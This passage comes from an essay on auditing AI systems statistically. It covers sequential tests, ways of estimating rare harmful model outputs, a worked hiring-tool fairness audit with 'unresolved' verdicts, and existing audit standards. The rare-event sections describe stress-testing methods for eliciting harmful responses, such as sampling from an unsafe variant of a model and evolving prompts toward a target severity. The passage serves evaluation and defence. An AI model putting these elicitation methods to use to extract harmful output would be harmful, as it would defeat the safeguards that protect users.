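An auditor whose search finds nothing would like to conclude that there is nothing to find. Zhou and colleagues work out when this is justified by testing two null hypotheses together:

- **The model's null** is that every group above a minimum size meets the performance standard.
- **The auditor's null** is that, within a budget of m cases, this search strategy will settle on groups that fall below the standard.

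The auditor tests the model's null by betting on failures, as in the chatbot example. Rejecting it means that the system has a fault. To test the auditor's null, they bet on acceptable answers instead, starting with case m. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no test with a 5% error rate can have more than 5% power to reject the auditor's null, and so pass the system, because the strategy might still find a fault with the cases it has left. From then on, passing takes a run of acceptable answers. If the standard is 90% and the auditor bets that the system achieves 98%, each acceptable answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 1.09 and each harmful one by 0.2. The auditor needs 36 acceptable answers in a row to reach 20, the threshold for a pass, and each harmful answer adds about 19 to that number. With a budget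 of m = 50, a pass takes at least 85 cases.

Even then, the formal conclusion is only that the strategy, at some point after using its budget, chose a group that met the standard. This could happen because the system has no fault or because the strategy missed one. With a weak strategy, both nulls can be false at once, and the system can correctly pass the audit despite having a fault.

Their main theorem rules this out for any strategy that, given enough cases, always settles on failing groups if any exist. As the budget grows, a system then passes if and only if every sizeable group meets the standard. The theorem does not establish how large the budget must be. An auditor can investigate this by running the strategy on systems with known faults, as with the positive controls for red teams.

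Zhou and colleagues compared fixed sampling plans with an adaptive auditor that used each case to update its predictions of where the system would fail. They used questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and simulated systems that did worse on chemistry. The adaptive auditor found the faults far more often. The fixed plans often missed them, and the tests then frequently passed the faulty systems. None of the methods reported a fault in a system that had none.

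Some audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. In the clearest example, an "oracle" auditor needed 15 to 25 because it already knew where the fault was. An auditor who has to find the fault first should expect to need more. The better search strategies also took more cases to clear a sound system, because they kept choosing the groups where the system did worst.

A second experiment audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, above the standard of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the most powerful test often detected the fault. Zhou and colleagues counted only groups that made up at least 5% of the data. Each category was about 3.6% of the data, so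 a fault confined to one category would not have counted. An auditor therefore has to choose the minimum group size as carefully as the tolerance.

### Failures too rare to sample directly

Betting helps when failures are concentrated in groups the auditor can find, but not much when any prompt might produce a failure once in a million attempts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability μ appears about once in 1/μ ordinary runs. Yet a product that gives a million responses a day would have at least one one-in-a-million failure on 63% of days.

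*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It also warns that an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste the auditor's effort. The four methods below are meant to reach rarer events with fewer samples, and they need different kinds of access.

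| Method | Access needed | Possible with queries alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts | Probabilities of particular outputs, or many responses to each prompt | Yes, but often expensive |
| Sampling from a less safe model | The model's weights | No |
| Adding up harmful branches | Probabilities of each next word, and internal activations | No |
| Reaching a rare event in steps | Prompts, responses and a graded measure of severity | Yes |

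### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has never produced a failure may still have a probability of 0.1%. The highest probability in a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows, and Jones and colleagues found that this rise often follows a regular pattern.

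Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3, so a tenfold increase in prompts moves the logarithm a quarter of the way to zero. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a logarithm of −2.25, or a probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a logarithm of about −1.69, or a probability of about 2%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, after transforming them so that this pattern becomes a straight line.

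One study tested forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts, made from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give false reassurance.

Most of these experiments used the model's probabilities for a specific harmful output, which many commercial services do not provide. An auditor with only query access can estimate elicitation probabilities by repeating each prompt. Jones and colleagues tried this with 100 responses per prompt, or 500 when too few prompts had produced any failures. At 100 responses each, 1,000 prompts take 100,000 queries, and most probabilities below 1% will still be estimated as zero. The auditor could save queries by repeating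 only the prompts that seem riskiest.

The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not hold if attackers adapt to the model. The pattern may also change beyond the range of the test. In addition, a line fitted to ten points can shift considerably if one of them changes.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes failures common enough to count, then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create a less safe version of a model and sample its responses to a prompt. They weight each harmful response by

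probability under the original model ÷ probability under the less safe model.

Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the less safe model are harmful, with an average weight of 0.001. The estimated probability that a response from the original model is harmful is then 100 × 0.001/500, or 0.02%. If that estimate is correct, 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time.

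In tests on five small open models, these estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. In the direct sampling, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

The method requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor can use it on open models but needs the developer's cooperation for others. It also assumes that the less safe version produces the kinds of harmful responses that the original would. If that version almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and may look precise because the harmful responses it does produce have similar importance weights. When Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against direct sampling, they left out requests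 for which 10,000 samples contained no harmful responses, so the check provides little evidence about accuracy on the rarest failures.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to another with the same meaning. Rewording a request often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In one case the estimate rose from about five in a trillion to 0.15%. An auditor should estimate the risk for many wordings before drawing conclusions about a topic.

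### Adding up harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. Unlike an estimate, which can be too high or too low, the bound does not depend on chance in sampling. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing from a list of possibilities with known probabilities. Its possible responses to a prompt form a tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of the probabilities along it. A search program explores the branches that seem most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of those that do. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so the true probability is at least as high.

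In one experiment with a small Llama model, direct sampling produced no harmful responses, which gave a 95% upper bound of 5.2% on their probability. With the same amount of generated text, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 0.00004%. The model can therefore produce the harmful output, but the gap between the bounds leaves the actual rate almost unknown.

The program guides its search with the model's internal activations and needs the probability of every step, so query access is not enough. The bound is certain only if the judge correctly identifies harmful text. In several experiments, the judge looked for any of three listed terms, which could also appear in a harmless answer. The method can prove that a failure is possible, but a very low bound does not show that a system is safe, because the search may have missed the most likely harmful branches.

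### Reaching a rare event in steps

An auditor with only query access can divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a response has to pass through levels of increasing severity, then

P(most severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × P(level 3 given level 2) × …

For example, an event with a probability of one in 1,000 can be split into three steps with a probability of 10% each. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this idea in their RARETRAP method, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. The method tests 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It then makes small random changes to these prompts, keeping only changes whose responses are at least as severe as the least severe of those 100. It repeats the process with the resulting set of 1,000 prompts until enough responses reach the target severity.

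One target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. The first three steps each had a probability of 10%, and about a third of the last set reached the target. The estimated probability from 3,700 queries was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. The same number of random prompts would have produced one or two such responses on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimate from 1,900 queries was 1.3%.

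Eshra and colleagues make clear that these figures are not failure rates in use. They generated prompts by using a second language model to convert random numbers into words, and the results depend heavily on which second model they use. For one NVIDIA model, the probability of an overlong response was 55% with one prompt-generating model and 0.9% with another. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the estimate for Claude describes the model and filter together.

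The method needs severity to increase in steps that lead towards the failure. Response length increases this way, but a model that behaves perfectly until a particular phrase triggers a dangerous answer would show no intermediate steps. The theory also assumes that a prompt always receives the same response, which was not true of the two commercial models. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four configurations they compared, but they do not claim accuracy for much rarer events.

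To estimate how often a system fails in live use, an auditor would have to start with real prompts and find a way to vary them without changing the mix of questions users ask. Without that, the auditor can use the method to compare models on the same artificial prompts or to find severe failures worth investigating, but not to certify that a deployed system fails less often than a stated rate.

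## Writing the verdict: a worked audit

After testing, an auditor has to turn estimates and intervals into a verdict that people will act on. Suppose the auditor has a year of records from a hiring tool, covering 7,760 applicants. Before seeing the data, the auditor decided to accept a gap of up to 5 percentage points, in either direction, between each group's selection rate and a reference group's. The company supplied every record, and every applicant stated their group.

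| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Gap (points) | Interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | | | |
| A | 1,200 | 492 | 41% | 9 | 5.1 to 12.9 | Problem |
| B | 2,500 | 1,225 | 49% | 1 | −2.1 to 4.1 | Within tolerance |
| C | 60 | 27 | 45% | 5 | −10.5 to 20.5 | Unresolved |

A negative gap means that the tool favoured the group over the reference group.

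### From intervals to verdicts

For group A, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.50 × 0.50/4000 + 0.41 × 0.59/1200) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. Because there are three comparisons, the auditor applies a Bonferroni correction, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39. The interval therefore extends 3.9 points either side of 9. With this correction, all three intervals contain the true gaps in at least 95% of such audits.

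The auditor reports a problem if the whole interval lies outside the tolerated range of −5 to 5, and reports that the group is within tolerance if the whole interval lies inside it. Any other result is unresolved. Both firm verdicts come from the same intervals, so the chance of even one wrong firm verdict is at most 5%.

The tool as a whole fails because of group A. If A had been within tolerance, the overall verdict would have been unresolved, since a pass requires every group to be within tolerance.

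The observed gap for A is 5.5 standard errors from zero, so the tool almost certainly selects A at a lower rate than the reference group. But the verdict on A is narrow. If the tool had selected two more people from A, the lower end of the interval would have been 4.9 and the verdict would have been unresolved. Readers can see how narrow it is only if the auditor publishes the interval with the verdict.

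### What other rules would have reported

An auditor who reported only significant gaps would report a disparity for A and none for B or C, because an ordinary test of exact parity gives a p-value of 0.43 for B and 0.44 for C. This would treat B and C alike, even though the data on B rule out a gap of more than about 4 points, while the data on C are compatible with a selection rate 20 points below the reference group's.

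All three groups would pass the four-fifths rule, because their impact ratios are 0.82, 0.98 and 0.90. A New York City audit might leave out C's ratio, since C makes up less than 2% of the applicants.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a fairness score equal to the distance from zero to the nearer end of a group's interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. With the intervals above, A scores 5.1, while B and C again get the same result, 0. The score is useful for its main purpose, stopping developers from adjusting a model in response to noise, but a score of 0 can't be used to clear a group.

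Roy and colleagues divide each observed gap by the minimum detectable effect and treat a result below 1 as a sign of too little data. By that standard, their tests lacked power for 12 of the 15 patient characteristics. But this ratio does not distinguish B from C either, because it is about a quarter for both, even though the minimum detectable effect is about 4 points for B and 20 for C. The auditor should instead compare the minimum detectable effect with the tolerance of 5 points, which C far exceeds and B does not.

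### Why two verdicts are not enough

If the only verdicts are pass and fail, the auditor has to give C one of them. Passing C gives false reassurance, and failing it accuses the company of a disparity that may not exist. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result can mean there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small, and that the printed output looks the same in all three cases. A third verdict at least separates cases where the group was too small from cases where there is no disparity.

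Financial auditors already have a similar option. Under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

An "unresolved" verdict does not tell a regulator whether to let a company use the tool, but the regulator can still decide without pretending that the evidence is conclusive. Suppose it considers allowing a tool with a 10-point gap four times as bad as restricting a fair one. Under the decision rule that Kaur uses for AI models, it should allow the tool only if the probability of a 10-point gap is 20% or less. C's observed gap of 5 points is halfway between 0 and 10, so the data fit both possibilities about equally well and barely change the probability. A regulator who thought a 10-point gap 10% likely before the audit should therefore allow the tool, and one who thought it 30% likely should restrict it. The decision depends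 on other evidence, such as complaints or the tool's treatment of group A, and the regulator should say so.

A more serious objection is that companies could use "unresolved" as a permanent excuse. If the verdict has no consequences, a company gains as much from a small sample as it would under a rule that passes every nonsignificant result. The verdict should therefore have an expiry date, with a consequence that the regulator sets in advance, such as a restriction on use. The auditor should also record why the data are missing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Such an inference would be unfair to a company that supplied all its data but had few applicants from group C.

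Some groups will stay unresolved for a long time whatever the company does. Even if the tool treats C exactly like the reference group, the auditor would need about 1,400 applicants from C for an 80% chance of clearing the tool. At 60 applicants a year, that would take about 23 years, and the company will replace the tool long before then. It is more realistic to report how the upper limit on the gap falls over time. After four years, an observed gap of zero would rule out a true gap of more than about 8 points.

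Collecting more data on small groups also costs money and intrudes on privacy. An auditor who can't afford to resolve a cell can still report it as unresolved. Publishing results can also compromise privacy. If a report shows that the tool rejected all four applicants from a group, anyone who knows that a particular member of the group applied also learns the outcome. For very small cells, the auditor can publish the verdict with a range such as "fewer than 10 applicants" and give the exact counts to the regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for audits of leading AI developers, with full reports for boards and some regulators and summaries for the public.

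### What to do about an unresolved group

The most direct response is to collect more data. If other employers use the same model with the same cut-off score, the auditor can combine their applicants from group C. The auditor can also include applicants from earlier years if the tool has not changed.

While the data accumulate, the company can restrict how it uses the tool. For example, a recruiter could review every rejection before it becomes final. Reviewing only group C's rejections would take less work, but treating applicants differently because of race or sex may itself be illegal, so the company may have to review all rejections, or those close to the cut-off in every group. Some other systems are easier to restrict. A developer whose chatbot has too few test results on medical questions in Thai can switch off medical answers in Thai until it has more.

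Monitoring after release can catch a severe failure quickly but is slow to find a moderate one. If the tool started rejecting everyone from group C, an alarm set for ten rejections in a row would go off after about two months. If the tool selected half of the group, the alarm would go off in only about 2.5% of years. The paired betting test from the previous section would need an average of about 300 applicants from group C, or five years' worth, to find a 10-point gap.

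The alarm threshold also has to suit the population. Roy and colleagues simulated a monitor that adds up increases in a gap over successive groups of 1,200 patients and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Whether it missed a real change or raised a false alarm depended much more on the simulated population than on the disease, so a threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another.

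A different kind of evidence is often the quickest to get. If the tool reads résumés, the auditor can test matched pairs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the tool's decisions differ in 13% of pairs, about 700 pairs would usually be enough to show that a name associated with group C changes the selection rate by less than 5 points. The auditor can also examine the features the tool uses, as suggested earlier for very small groups. Neither check would resolve the gap in real outcomes, so the auditor should report the results beside the "unresolved" verdict without changing it.

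For group C, matched pairs and human review of rejections are the best first steps because both can begin right away. Waiting for more applicants is reasonable only if these steps are also under way.

### The published wording

A summary of this audit might read:

> This audit covers version 4.2 of the tool and all 7,760 people who applied in 2025. The auditor excluded nobody, and every applicant stated their group. The tolerance, set before the auditor saw the data, is a gap of 5 percentage points from the reference group's selection rate of 50% (2,000 of 4,000). The verdict for group A is **problem**. The tool selected 492 of 1,200 applicants (41%), and the gap is between 5.1 and 12.9 points. The verdict for group B is **within tolerance**. The tool selected 1,225 of 2,500 applicants (49%), and the gap is between 2.1 points in the group's favour and 4.1 points against it. The verdict for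 group C is **unresolved**. The tool selected 27 of 60 applicants (45%), and the gap is between 10.5 points in the group's favour and 20.5 points against it. These results are not evidence that the tool treats group C acceptably. The auditor made only these three comparisons, and the intervals have 95% confidence jointly. The smallest gaps that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting were about 5 points for A, 4 for B and 20 for C.

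Each of these details can change how to interpret the verdicts. If the auditor had tested 20 groups and published only three, the correct interval for A would run from 4.1 to 13.9 points, and A would be unresolved. Excluding 100 of A's rejected applicants because their files were incomplete would cut the observed gap to 5.3 points, and A would again be unresolved.

Missing data matter just as much. If three more applicants had not stated their group, and all three belonged to A and had been selected, the true verdict on A would be unresolved. B's verdict is more robust and would hold even if the tool had rejected another 50 applicants who had not stated their group and all of them belonged to B.

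The verdicts apply only to the version they name. If the company retrains the tool to fix the problem with A, it can't keep using the old result for B, because the new version may treat B differently. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every certificate name the model version and safety settings it covers, and that auditors downgrade it after any material change until they have reviewed the system again.

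### Extra details for safety tests

The same three verdicts work for failure rates. Suppose the tolerance is a failure rate of 1% and an auditor tests 40 independent prompts in a single cell. Even with no failures, the upper confidence bound is 7.2%, so the auditor cannot show that the cell is within tolerance. With up to two failures, the cell is unresolved, and with three or more, the auditor can report a problem. Any reproducible failure belongs in the report, whatever the verdict.

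The auditor has to state the number of failures and the trial unit, which is what counts as one independent attempt. In the Claude 2 test described earlier, the unit was the prompt. Four of 328 prompts failed, and Kaur gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which an evaluator would fill in for each kind of harm. The fields include the trial unit, the counts, the number of answers per prompt, how strongly those answers are correlated, the upper bound, the minimum detectable effect, and how often the same procedure finds the fault in a model known to have it. The "observed power" field is unfortunately named, but Kaur defines it against an effect size chosen in advance, so it avoids the circular calculation that Hoenig and Heisey criticised. In the last field, the evaluator records whether the harm may be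 too rare for any feasible benchmark to detect. If so, the developer should say what other evidence it relies on.

The template is long, but evaluators could fill in the counts, answers per prompt and exact bound from data they already have. Measuring how often the procedure detects a known fault may require new work. The template has no separate field for the model's version or settings, so an auditor should add one.

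### What current standards ask for

New York City's rules for hiring tools already require auditors to publish the size of each group and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. They do not require a tolerance, an interval or a minimum detectable effect.

Guidance on testing language models puts more emphasis on uncertainty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for third-party evaluators. It recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, choosing the number of test items by power analysis where possible, and recording the model version, provider and settings. It also describes registering the plan in advance as best practice.

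However, the guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. An auditor could follow it completely, publish a very wide interval for a small cell, and still call the cell clean.

One of its recommendations also reduces power. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests that evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model use 70% to 80% of the items for this and keep 20% to 30% for the reported result. With 500 items, that leaves 100 to 150 for the result. At an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error rises from about 4 points to between 8 and 10. Auditors should still keep the final items separate, because testing on items used for tuning can exaggerate performance, but they should plan the size of the final set first.

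The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January 2026, is a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* is a statistical report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026).

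According to the summary in NIST's *New Report*, evaluators often don't say whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. If the questions are a random sample from the wider set, the interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 74% to 86%. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions beyond the test needs this interval.

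Keller and colleagues also recommend mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. These can give narrower intervals but rely on more assumptions, which NIST says evaluators should disclose. An auditor should be especially careful when such assumptions move a small cell from unresolved to within tolerance, as with the shrinkage methods described earlier.

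The International Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements are sensible, but these terms alone do not set a tolerance or determine what verdict an auditor should give when a cell has too little data.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading developers. At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system and relies heavily on what the company says. At the fourth, auditors monitor the company continuously and can detect deliberate deception. The researchers estimate that a first-level audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

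Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how far the auditor depended on the company, which a confidence interval cannot show, but they do not measure power. In their example of a first-level conclusion, auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" in three weeks of testing. A reader would also need to know how many attacks the auditors tried and what success rate they could have detected. Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of problem that each level would miss. Their list of contents for an audit report includes scope, exclusions, assurance level and reasoning, but not sample sizes, confidence intervals or power.

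### Who could require the missing details

The simplest change would be for New York City to require auditors to publish an interval and a minimum detectable effect for each group. Auditors already have the counts, so this would add almost no cost. The city could also require them to label a group "unresolved" when its interval is too wide to support a verdict. This would need a tolerance, which the city has so far avoided setting, but it could let auditors choose one and publish their reasons.

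Brundage and colleagues want the auditors of leading AI developers to be overseen by a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. It could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Such a body would probably need legislation and could take years to create. Illinois has an earlier opportunity because the first outside audits under its new law are not due until January 2028.

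Buyers and insurers can act sooner. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements when they buy AI systems, and they expect insurers to use audits when pricing risks. A government department or large employer could write the reporting list into its next contract and refuse to count an unresolved group as a pass. Companies that sell to many customers would then have a reason to produce the same report for all of them. Contracts will not protect people affected by systems whose buyers do not ask for the report, so legislation is still needed for tools that decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care.
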